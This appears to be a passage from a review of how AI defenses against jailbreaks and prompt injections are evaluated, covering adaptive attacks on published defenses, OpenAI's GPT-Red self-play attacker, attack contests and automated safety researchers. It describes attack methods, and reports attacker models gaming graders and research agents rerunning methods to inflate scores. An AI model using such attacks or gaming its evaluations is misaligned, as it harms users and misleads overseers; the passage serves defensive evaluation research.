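Developers also train defenses on generated attacks. They collect prompts that get past a model's safeguards, then train the model to refuse them or a separate filter to block them. Most of these prompts are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model will help with it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email, so that the model follows them.

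People who build such defenses usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attack achieves its goal. Many report a rate near zero on attacks they did not use in training. How reassuring this is depends on how much those attacks differ from the ones they did use.

### Four degrees of "unseen"

An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same general method, such as asking the model to play a character or writing the request in code. Suppose a developer trains a filter on role-play and coded requests. A tester could then try four kinds of unseen attack, each more demanding than the one before:

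- New prompts from a known family. The tester writes more role-play and coded requests.
- A family left out of training. The tester uses a method that already existed but that the developer withheld, such as leading the model toward the request over a long conversation.
- A newer family. The tester uses methods that people invented after the developer had finished the filter.
- An adaptive attacker. The tester attacks the finished filter itself, sees which attempts it blocks, and revises them until one gets through.

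Only the adaptive attacker searches for prompts that the filter misses. The other tests use prompts chosen independently of the filter. An adaptive attacker doesn't need a new family of attacks, because a reworded role-play request is enough if the filter misses it.

Adaptive testing also avoids the bias of adversarial benchmarks, because the tester attacks each defense separately, as Bowman and Dahl recommended for competitions.

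### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks reached rates above 90% against most of the defenses.

In each of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes prompts, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to propose more. In one version, an attacker language model gets five tries per session and sees the defended system's reply and a score after each. It runs 32 sessions per target, and training then shifts it toward whatever worked. In another version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts and a second model grades them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The team noticed no completely new strategy among the prompts from this search, which adapted known ideas to each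 target.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors tried to plant instructions in the data an AI agent read while doing tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and chat. They could see how the agent responded and try again. Each of the 40 challenges was beaten by at least one competitor.

Three of the 12 defenses train the model itself on generated attacks:

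| Defense | Meant to stop | Test | Adaptive attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Harmful requests from the HarmBench collection | Trained attacker model | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injections | Making the model output a set phrase instead of its answer | Trained attacker model | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injections | AgentDojo scenarios | Search | 96% |

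MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. They had trained the model on templated injections in tasks without tools, so the defense worked on new prompts in a new setting. But it gave almost no protection against an attacker who could keep trying. The search succeeded in every scenario against Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which MetaSecAlign was built, so the defensive training stopped the search in only about three of the 80 scenarios.

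Defenses that learned from attacks in other ways did little better. RPO, which adds to the prompt an instruction optimized against generated attacks, failed 98% of the time. Three filters were small classifiers trained on known attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, the search got past two of them at least 90% of the time and past the third, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

These results are credible partly because one of the main contributors, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped create StruQ. The team also checked the successful attacks by hand. This proved necessary in the StruQ test, where the attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times, without revealing a real weakness.

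Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they kept each defense's original test and chose the attack they expected to work best against it. The 100% for Circuit Breakers and the 96% for MetaSecAlign therefore don't show that MetaSecAlign is safer.

The headline rates also depend on which models and scenarios the team counts. On the 29 scenarios that both the search and the contestants tried, the search succeeded on 69%, and at least one contestant succeeded on each. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Comparing the whole group of contestants with a single run of the search favors the contestants, and the team expects that repeated runs would have done better.

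Nasr and colleagues explain the failures by analogy with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also gave no lasting protection. Image classifiers have gained real robustness only from training that creates new attacks against the current model at every step, and that robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in training. This fits the experiments with question writers, in which adversarial training data helped mainly on similar material.

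Even training against a changing attacker doesn't always stop new attacks. Data Sentinel trained its detector to withstand adaptive injections and reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues still got the protected model to do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. Their attack redefined the user's task instead of overriding it, which the training probably didn't cover.

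### What a score of zero was worth

Nasr and colleagues claim that defenses with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Their own AgentDojo results don't support this. They tested four models, each alone and with seven added defenses, which makes 32 combinations. The fixed attacks never succeeded against 12 of these, and the search then succeeded in 69% of scenarios on average. For the other 20 combinations, the average was 93%. (Both averages are calculated from the published results.)

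A fixed test therefore gave some indication of which systems were harder to break. But eight of the 12 combinations used GPT-5 Mini, against which the fixed attacks failed even without an added defense. The test mostly measured differences between models and did little to measure how much protection a defense added. It was also a very poor guide to the level of risk, since a success rate of zero on the fixed attacks corresponded to 69% under the search.

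### Families left out of training

Some defenses work against attack families that their developers withheld from training. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that leaves a model's weights unchanged. It learns to amplify or weaken the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text.

The smaller of their two training sets had only 30 prompts, half of them harmless. The 15 harmful ones were five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five prompts from GCG, an automated method that uses a model's gradients to find text that makes the model comply. The team then tested five models on 2,115 new harmful prompts of nine types, including six types that were not in the training data. On average, the models refused 71.2% of these prompts without a defense and 96.6% with AttentionSwitch.

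However, five of the six left-out attack types also use gradients to search for text that makes a model comply, and one is an extension of GCG. Only PAIR uses a clearly different method, in which a language model rewrites a request until the target complies. The table shows the share of prompts refused by the two models that were weakest without a defense. One PAIR figure is calculated from the published averages.

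| Type of attack | In the training data? | DeepSeek 7B, undefended | DeepSeek 7B, defended | OpenChat 7B, undefended | OpenChat 7B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | Yes | 43.8% | 72.8% | 48.9% | 74.0% |
| GCG | Yes | 58.3% | 93.2% | 35.3% | 94.9% |
| Five relatives of GCG | No | 51.5–71.9% | 94.9–97.9% | 28.1–52.3% | 90.6–97.5% |
| PAIR | No | 37.9% | 81.3% | 30.2% | 82.1% |

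The protection carried over to PAIR, but less completely than to attacks related to GCG. Both defended models did worst on human-written jailbreaks, even though the training data included some. Leaving an attack family out of training does not necessarily make a test harder, because families differ greatly in how varied their attacks are. With 60 harmful training prompts instead of 15, both models refused more than 94% of the human-written jailbreaks.

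Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, which refused 85.2% of these attacks on average, compared with 59.2% without a defense. The 85.2% can't be compared directly with the 96.6%, because this test used a version of AttentionSwitch trained only on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts. It is a good result for a defense that had never trained on a jailbreak, but more than a quarter of the attacks on DeepSeek succeeded.

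These were standard attack methods aimed at a new target, not adapted to exploit how AttentionSwitch works. Nasr and colleagues criticize this practice because an attacker who studies a defense will often do better. So AttentionSwitch has passed a test on attack families left out of training, most of them closely related to one that was included, and a mild version of the adaptive test. The experiments did not include attacks invented after its development.

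Refusal rates on harmful prompts also mean little without a measure of how often the models help with harmless requests. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 prompts, the models refused 96.1% of the attacks but helped with only 24.6% of harmless requests, compared with 97.7% with AttentionSwitch.

### An independent comparison of light defenses

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared seven openly available models on 250 fixed prompts each. It also tested four simple defenses on two of the models, with 20 prompts per model. The most effective defense, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests however they are worded, cut the attack success rate from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on the other.

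This evidence is weak. A rate of 10% on 20 prompts means two successes, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 30%. The automatic judge for the defense tests checked for phrases on a list of refusals but recognized only straight apostrophes, so in the wider comparison it counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. Niloy and Rahaman call the defense results provisional for this reason.

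None of the four defenses was trained on attacks, so the study does not retest Circuit Breakers, StruQ or MetaSecAlign. Its best-performing defense resembles the prompt-based defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke more than 95% of the time.

### Retraining when new attacks appear

A developer who can't anticipate a new attack family may still be able to respond quickly once it appears. Doing so makes the family a known one, and defenses are usually good at blocking new prompts from known families.

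Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how fast a fixed defense goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They retrained it every week on the new prompts, using its own judgments as labels. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests. Self-labeling worked as well as having people label every prompt.

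Retraining of this kind works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. If the detector mistakes a completely new attack for a harmless request, it will train on that mistake the following week. Piet and colleagues therefore added a monitor that tests whether a suspected jailbreak works, regardless of how it looks. The monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches it to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall, more than the retrained detector, but caught some that the detector missed.

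Misses rose only slightly, to 5.5%, but Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The jailbreaks also came from public collections, and some of the dates reflect how popular a prompt was on a sharing website. The study shows that a frozen detector gradually missed more of the newer human-written jailbreaks in 2023, but not how long it would have stayed effective against attackers trying to evade it.

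In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples a defender needs. They chose six attack strategies and gave the defense one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the team trained an input filter on them. The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks using the same strategies. It fell more than 15-fold on altered versions, such as those with a different code or added misspellings.

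Without the imitations, the filter let through 12% of attacks across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it had all 1,000 of them. An alternative defense, which blocked text matching automatically written patterns, also did well on the same strategies but lost much more of its advantage on the altered ones. It had fitted the wording of the examples more closely than the method behind them.

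The altered versions fall between new prompts and a left-out family. Peng and colleagues wrote them in advance to imitate how attackers might respond, so the attackers in the test never saw the updated filter. The researchers acknowledge that people who know how the retraining works may find ways to exploit it.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in daily use at the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies. When staff confirm a new type of attack or harmful topic, they supply at least 30 examples. Language models generate about 4,000 training prompts from them, half harmful and half harmless, and the system selects those that best correct the current filter's errors. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. In two months, the system resolved 14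 of 15 new threats without people having to take over.

That figure comes from the company that sells the filter. It counts updates that were good enough to release, but doesn't measure whether attackers later got around them. The process also starts only after someone has noticed the problem. For instance, one of its warning signals sends unusual conversations to staff only once at least 30 of them form a cluster.

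### Does raising the cost of an attack count?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A defender could argue that slowing attacks is still useful because real attackers have limited time and money. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, but they would not call a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in a day.

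Their AgentDojo results give some idea of how much harder the defenses make it to find a successful attack. The table shows the median number of queries before the search first succeeded, leaving out scenarios in which it never did.

| System | Success rate, fixed attacks | Success rate, search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
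| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B with PIGuard | 0% | 64% | 93 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |

Training on attacks made the search take about 2.6 times as many queries without hurting performance on ordinary tasks, but 37 queries is still very little work for a program. Adding PIGuard made the search even harder and stopped about a third of the attacks, but it also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed.

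A defense can also hinder human attackers much more than automated ones. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and flags any action the agent takes both times. In the contest, it cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, so people needed roughly 28 times as many attempts. The automated search still succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON in 89% of scenarios, and its median number of queries rose only from 13 to 20. The size of the gap is uncertain because the contest figures cover a single task and competitors may have put different amounts of effort into different challenges.

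Making attacks slower to find helps more when the defender also retrains. If an attacker needs d days to find a method that works and the defender needs p days to notice and block it, the attacker has a working method for a share p/(d + p) of the time. If p is one day, doubling d from four days to eight lowers that share from 20% to 11%. If the defender never retrains, the attacker eventually finds a method that keeps working, however large d is.

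This calculation assumes that defenders notice successful attacks, but someone who uses a method rarely and keeps it secret may never trigger an update. Sharing also weakens the argument, because once one person finds a jailbreak, others can copy it with little effort until developers block it. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation work with any harmful request, and some of those they studied came from a website where users voted for the best.

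The value of quick retraining depends mostly on how much harm a single successful attack can do. Peng and colleagues think it suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs long access to a model to do harm. If one answer could cause serious harm, an attacker needs to succeed only once, and blocking the method the next day is too late. In such cases, a defense that takes 93 queries to break instead of 14 provides very little safety.

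## Attack generators that train alongside the model they test

Developers can retrain a model on new attacks only after somebody has noticed them. They can also try to find attacks first by training an attacker model to keep looking for weaknesses while a defender model learns to resist. The game theorems described earlier cover an idealized form of this method, called self-play. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early step in this direction, in which the company used reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding desired behavior) to find attacks on the agent in its web browser.

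In July 2026 OpenAI presented a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, which it used to train its GPT-5.6 models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that training the attacker took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. They call it the largest published safety training run.

### How a round of training works

GPT-Red trained mostly on prompt injections. A round starts with an ordinary task, such as looking something up in a company's files, taken from the material OpenAI uses to improve its models' skills. The software pauses the defender partway through and lets GPT-Red edit one thing an outsider could plausibly control, such as a search result, the body of an email or a few unimportant files. GPT-Red also receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outside address. It can try drafts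 on the defender and revise them based on the reaction before submitting a final version. The defender then resumes the task with the edited material.

GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task. If it didn't have to finish the task, a defender could earn rewards by refusing to read any email.

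An attacker that could rewrite the user's own instructions would win every time, and the defender would learn nothing. Programs and language models therefore check each attack against the task's rules, such as which text GPT-Red may change and how long the change may be, and an invalid attack gets no reward. In GPT-Red's jailbreak practice, the checks reject any prompt that already contains the harmful material and only asks for a translation.

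Some false successes get through anyway. In one task, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The scoring program counted the answer as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this. Such prompts make up one of their six benchmarks for direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. A better score on that benchmark may partly mean that GPT-5.6 has learned how the scoring program interprets unclear rules.

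### Why attackers lose variety

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks because it earned no extra reward for finding other methods once one worked. A defender trained on those attacks would learn to block them, and would then look safe when tested against the same attacker.

Training only the attacker against a fixed defender had a similar effect. The attackers mainly got better at breaking that defender. They did worse against other defenders and were more likely to repeat one kind of attack.

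OpenAI addressed this by training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment, an early version of GPT-Red attacked nine frozen models, and the team then tried the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. The final GPT-Red trained against a collection of OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5.

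The evidence for this remedy is mostly qualitative. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks largely by reading them, and they give no figures for the collapse with a single defender. Attacks that fail to transfer show that the attacker adapts to its target, but not that it covers every kind of attack. The defenders also came from one company and probably shared much of their training, so they may share weaknesses, as the copies of RoBERTa did in Adversarial NLI. Training against a wider range of defenders rewards the attacker for using more of the methods it can produce, but it can't reward a method that the attacker never tries.

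In smaller experiments, OpenAI compared defenders trained against a self-play attacker with defenders trained against a fixed attacker that either could or could not revise its drafts. The self-play defenders were the most robust to held-out direct injections. However, five of the six benchmarks in this category consist of attacks written by OpenAI's own attacker models, so the comparison favors defenders that trained against similar attackers.

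Later versions of the attacker were also almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker showed little sign of the forgetting that Shirali and colleagues' model allows.

### GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public contest held in the last quarter of 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the contest's results. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a graphical interface. Contestants controlled one piece of outside material in each scenario. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent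 took the harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it.

The contestants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants did not seem to run out of attacks that worked. The most widely applicable attack was a template that, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. One contestant produced all 63 versions of it. A contest's findings can therefore depend heavily on whether one inventive person takes part.

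OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that announced the attacker, reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the contest's scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. These figures probably measure different things. The 13% is more likely an average over human attacks than the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, because contestants as a group broke even Claude Opus 4.5, the model they broke in the fewest scenarios, in 13 of 37 (35%). Language models without GPT-Red's training also did much better when they could revise their drafts. GPT-5.5, for example, roughly matched the humans with a single attack and clearly beat them when it could test its attacks on the defender.

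Other tests give better evidence that GPT-Red can work outside its training tasks. After practicing on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. On ten held-out tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

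GPT-Red also found a kind of attack that was new to OpenAI's researchers, in which text from outside imitates the model's own earlier reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an unconnected team found a very similar attack at about the same time, though OpenAI says that GPT-Red was first. Language models also identified the attack in 13,878 contest submissions, where its 4.3% success rate was the highest of any strategy. GPT-Red can therefore find methods that skilled people find, which is a good sign for its coverage, but this doesn't show how many of their methods it misses.

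According to MIT Technology Review, GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over a conversation, which people find easy, and at attacks hidden in images. People still find attacks that it misses, and one of OpenAI's responses is to give GPT-Red a human attack and ask for all the variations. Petri's auditors similarly depend on human-written seeds.

### How OpenAI held out its tests

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on five kinds of material that it had kept out of the model's robustness training:

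| Test | What OpenAI held out | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks | The half of GPT-Red's attacks that had worked most often; GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half | GPT-Red | Defender success between 50% and 89% |
| Left-out data sets | One data set in each area, such as web search | GPT-Red | Same range |
| Left-out area | All agentic coding tasks | GPT-Red | Same range |
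| New attacks in the contest's scenarios | The scenarios | GPT-Red, attacking GPT-5.6 directly | Attack success below 4% |
| Contest attacks replayed | The attacks | Human contestants | None succeeded |

In the last test, the automatic grader counted one success, but a person checked it and found a grading mistake.

Wallace and colleagues report that defender success on the first three tests rose to these levels although GPT-5.6 never saw the attacks in training. This is evidence of generalization, especially for coding, but only to new tasks and stronger prompts from an attacker whose style GPT-5.6 had already encountered. The attacks were split by strength rather than method, so the stronger half probably contains many of the same methods as the weaker half. Even at 89%, about one attack in nine succeeded, although mislabeled items make a perfect score impossible on some of these tests.

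Holding out a whole area also has a drawback if OpenAI released the model it tested, because that model was not trained on GPT-Red attacks on coding tasks. Coding agents can run commands and change files, so successful attacks on them can do a lot of damage.

The replayed human attacks are the only test in the table whose attacks did not come from GPT-Red. They were also old by the time OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on them, and nobody had designed them to fool it. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of them. Attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones, and none of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. Some attacks also fail on a second try against the model they first broke. The organizers had given each participating company the attacks on its own models for robustness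 research, so OpenAI may have used them to train earlier models, even though it held them out here. GPT-5.6's perfect score is better than Opus 4.5's, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist new attacks from contestants.

### An attacker that had finished learning

GPT-Red's new attacks in the contest's scenarios come closest to adaptive attacks, the most demanding of the four kinds of unseen attack described earlier, because GPT-Red could try attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them. But GPT-Red had learned only from defenders up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The defender therefore moved last, whereas the attacker did in the experiments of Nasr and colleagues.

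A stricter test would freeze GPT-5.6, keep training GPT-Red against it, and measure how often GPT-Red succeeds. The success rate would probably rise above 4%, since later attackers in OpenAI's experiments were better at breaking earlier defenders. The size of the increase would be the best available measure of whether GPT-5.6 has become harder to attack in general or has mainly learned to recognize one attacker.

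The size of the improvement also varies with how closely a test resembles the training. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, according to OpenAI. On attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, the defender's success rate rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks on Sol had an average success rate of 3.77%.

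These percentages are per attempt, while GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 is per scenario, so comparing them doesn't show a fall from 84% to under 4%. OpenAI reports that the rate per attempt fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. It also says GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, noting that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider, and that it has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. They plan to broaden its training in all three areas. But OpenAI wrote the attacks, trained the defender and ran nearly every test, and it does not intend to release GPT-Red, so outsiders can't repeat the main results.

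### GPT-5.6 under other people's attacks

The outside figures for GPT-5.6 come from a competitor, Anthropic. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports results on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. According to TechFeed, Anthropic built the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which were chosen because they work on many models. It replaced an older benchmark that Claude models had nearly saturated.

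The table sets these results beside the averages that TechRepublic gives for OpenAI's own indirect tests.

| Model | Anthropic's benchmark: attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | OpenAI's tests: success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

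On Anthropic's benchmark, Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI reports steady improvement against GPT-Red. The three GPT-5.6 models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Luna looks slightly safer than Sol under GPT-Red's attacks but more than twice as easy to break under Anthropic's. The differences in OpenAI's results are under one point and could be noise, but the gap between Luna and Sol on Anthropic's benchmark is probably too large to be noise.

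Anthropic benefits if Claude compares well with GPT models, and its models may have trained on attacks much like those in its own benchmark. Both are reasons to doubt the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and Sol, but they cast much less doubt on the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Sol, because Anthropic gains little from understating the progress between two OpenAI models.

The lack of progress has several possible explanations. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the post, so GPT-5.5 may already have had most of the benefit. Some of the benchmark's scenarios involve graphical interfaces, where attacks may depend on images, one of GPT-Red's weak areas. The two companies may also have run the models with different settings. But the result is also consistent with a blind spot, because the gains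 were large against the attacker used in training and almost zero against attacks that other people collected.

The benchmark also gives some idea of how much repeated attempts help an attacker. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to OpenAI's own figure. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 38% of the time. The measured figure was 20%, which suggests that attempts succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and almost never in others. An average rate per attempt therefore doesn't show in which scenarios a determined attacker is likely to succeed.

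### Self-play in academic research

Academic researchers have tried self-play on a much smaller scale, mostly against jailbreaks. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a single model acts as both attacker and defender. The model receives one of 5,000 harmful goals, writes a jailbreak for it, and then answers that jailbreak. A separate judge model scores the answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4.

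To prevent the model from forgetting, the system saves the jailbreaks that the defender handled badly and the goals for which the attacker found no working prompt. It later replays them, choosing those with the highest value of

(1 − r) + c·√(ln N/(n + 1)),

where r is the latest reward on that case, n is how often the system has replayed it, N is the number of saved cases and c is a constant. Cases that keep going badly, or that the system has rarely replayed, come up first. Like boosting, this gives repeated mistakes more weight, which the plain rounds in Shirali and colleagues' model do not. However, the system deletes a case once the model handles it well enough, so nothing would reveal a later relapse unless the attacker happened to find the same weakness again.

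Wang and colleagues tested the trained models against six known attack methods, including GCG and PAIR. The table shows the average attack success rate across the six, calculated from the published results.

| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| MART (attacker and defender improve in rounds) | 12.9% | 15.6% |
| Circuit Breakers | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| ACE-safety (another recent training method) | 3.5% | 6.9% |
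| Self-play with one model | 2.0% | 5.7% |

Self-play had the lowest average on both models, though ACE-safety did slightly better on three of the six methods with Vicuna. The model trained on jailbreaks it had written itself, so its resistance to established methods is some evidence that the training generalizes. But the attacker faced only one defender, and OpenAI's attackers tended to lose variety under that arrangement.

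Circuit Breakers let through only about 8% of the attacks here, although it had failed completely against Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker. These averages therefore reveal little about how a model would do against an adaptive attacker. Qwen trained with self-play let through 2%, but it could have a similar weakness, and testing for one would again mean training a new attacker against the finished model.

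## Automated researchers that optimize a safety score

AI agents can raise a safety score the way a human research team would, by running many experiments and keeping whatever works. These agents are the hardest case for a refreshed test because they can make far more attempts than people can and keep a record of all of them.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to agree with the user), compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) and concealing uncertainty. The original version, from August 2026, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably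 Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

### What the agents did and saw

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It then saw its scores, posted them on a leaderboard shared with the other agents, and tried again. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods per failure.

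The agents knew the names of the three to five public benchmarks they were optimizing, what each measured, and the untrained model's score on it. They did not see the questions used for scoring. The rules also banned training on any benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. Another instance of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code to enforce these rules.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closes. If a model scores 40% before training and 70% after, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so uneven progress lowers it. For example, shares of 80%, 80% and 10% give 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the overall score is zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical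 ability or ability to follow instructions.

Chen and colleagues kept two further tests from the agents. The first was a held-out benchmark for each failure, which tested for the same kind of bad behavior with different material. For power seeking and privacy, this was just another part of a benchmark that the agents were optimizing. The second was a Petri audit, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. The researchers used the held-out benchmarks to choose among the top three methods on the leaderboard, so only the Petri audit was not used for selection.

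### Optimized scores and fresh scores

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap on the benchmarks they optimized, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, and the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every Petri audit. The gains therefore carried over at least partly to other tests, but a method could lose most of its gain and still beat an untrained model.

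For deception, the results suggest that much of the improvement on the optimized benchmarks didn't carry over to Petri. The winning method closed 82% of the gap on those benchmarks. Petri scores the worst behavior in a conversation from 1 (best) to 10, and the method lowered the average from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the distance to 1. The same calculation for prompt injection gives 86%. The two kinds of score have different units, so the 54-point gap for deception reflects both overfitting and any difference in difficulty between the tests.

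Chen and colleagues provide better evidence by auditing weaker methods from the same leaderboards, with 100 conversations per method.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Climbing from the middle of the leaderboard to the top brought no improvement on the deception audit and only 0.4 points on the prompt injection audit. This would be expected if the later part of the search mostly overfitted, but the paper offers other explanations, such as a limit on how safe a small model can become in 30 minutes of training. The audits could also have missed a modest improvement, since the deception scores are uncertain by about 0.6 points.

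Chen and colleagues go too far in arguing that an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" whose questions it never sees. The design does rule out the guessing attack described earlier, because an agent that submits a trained model without knowing the questions can't adjust its answers one at a time. But the agent can still benefit from luck, as in the earlier example of 100 equally good teams. With about 200 questions per benchmark, the luckiest of 150 methods with a true accuracy of 50% would score about 59%. Combining several benchmarks reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

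Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that luck would give it a higher score. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of these were such reruns. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result.

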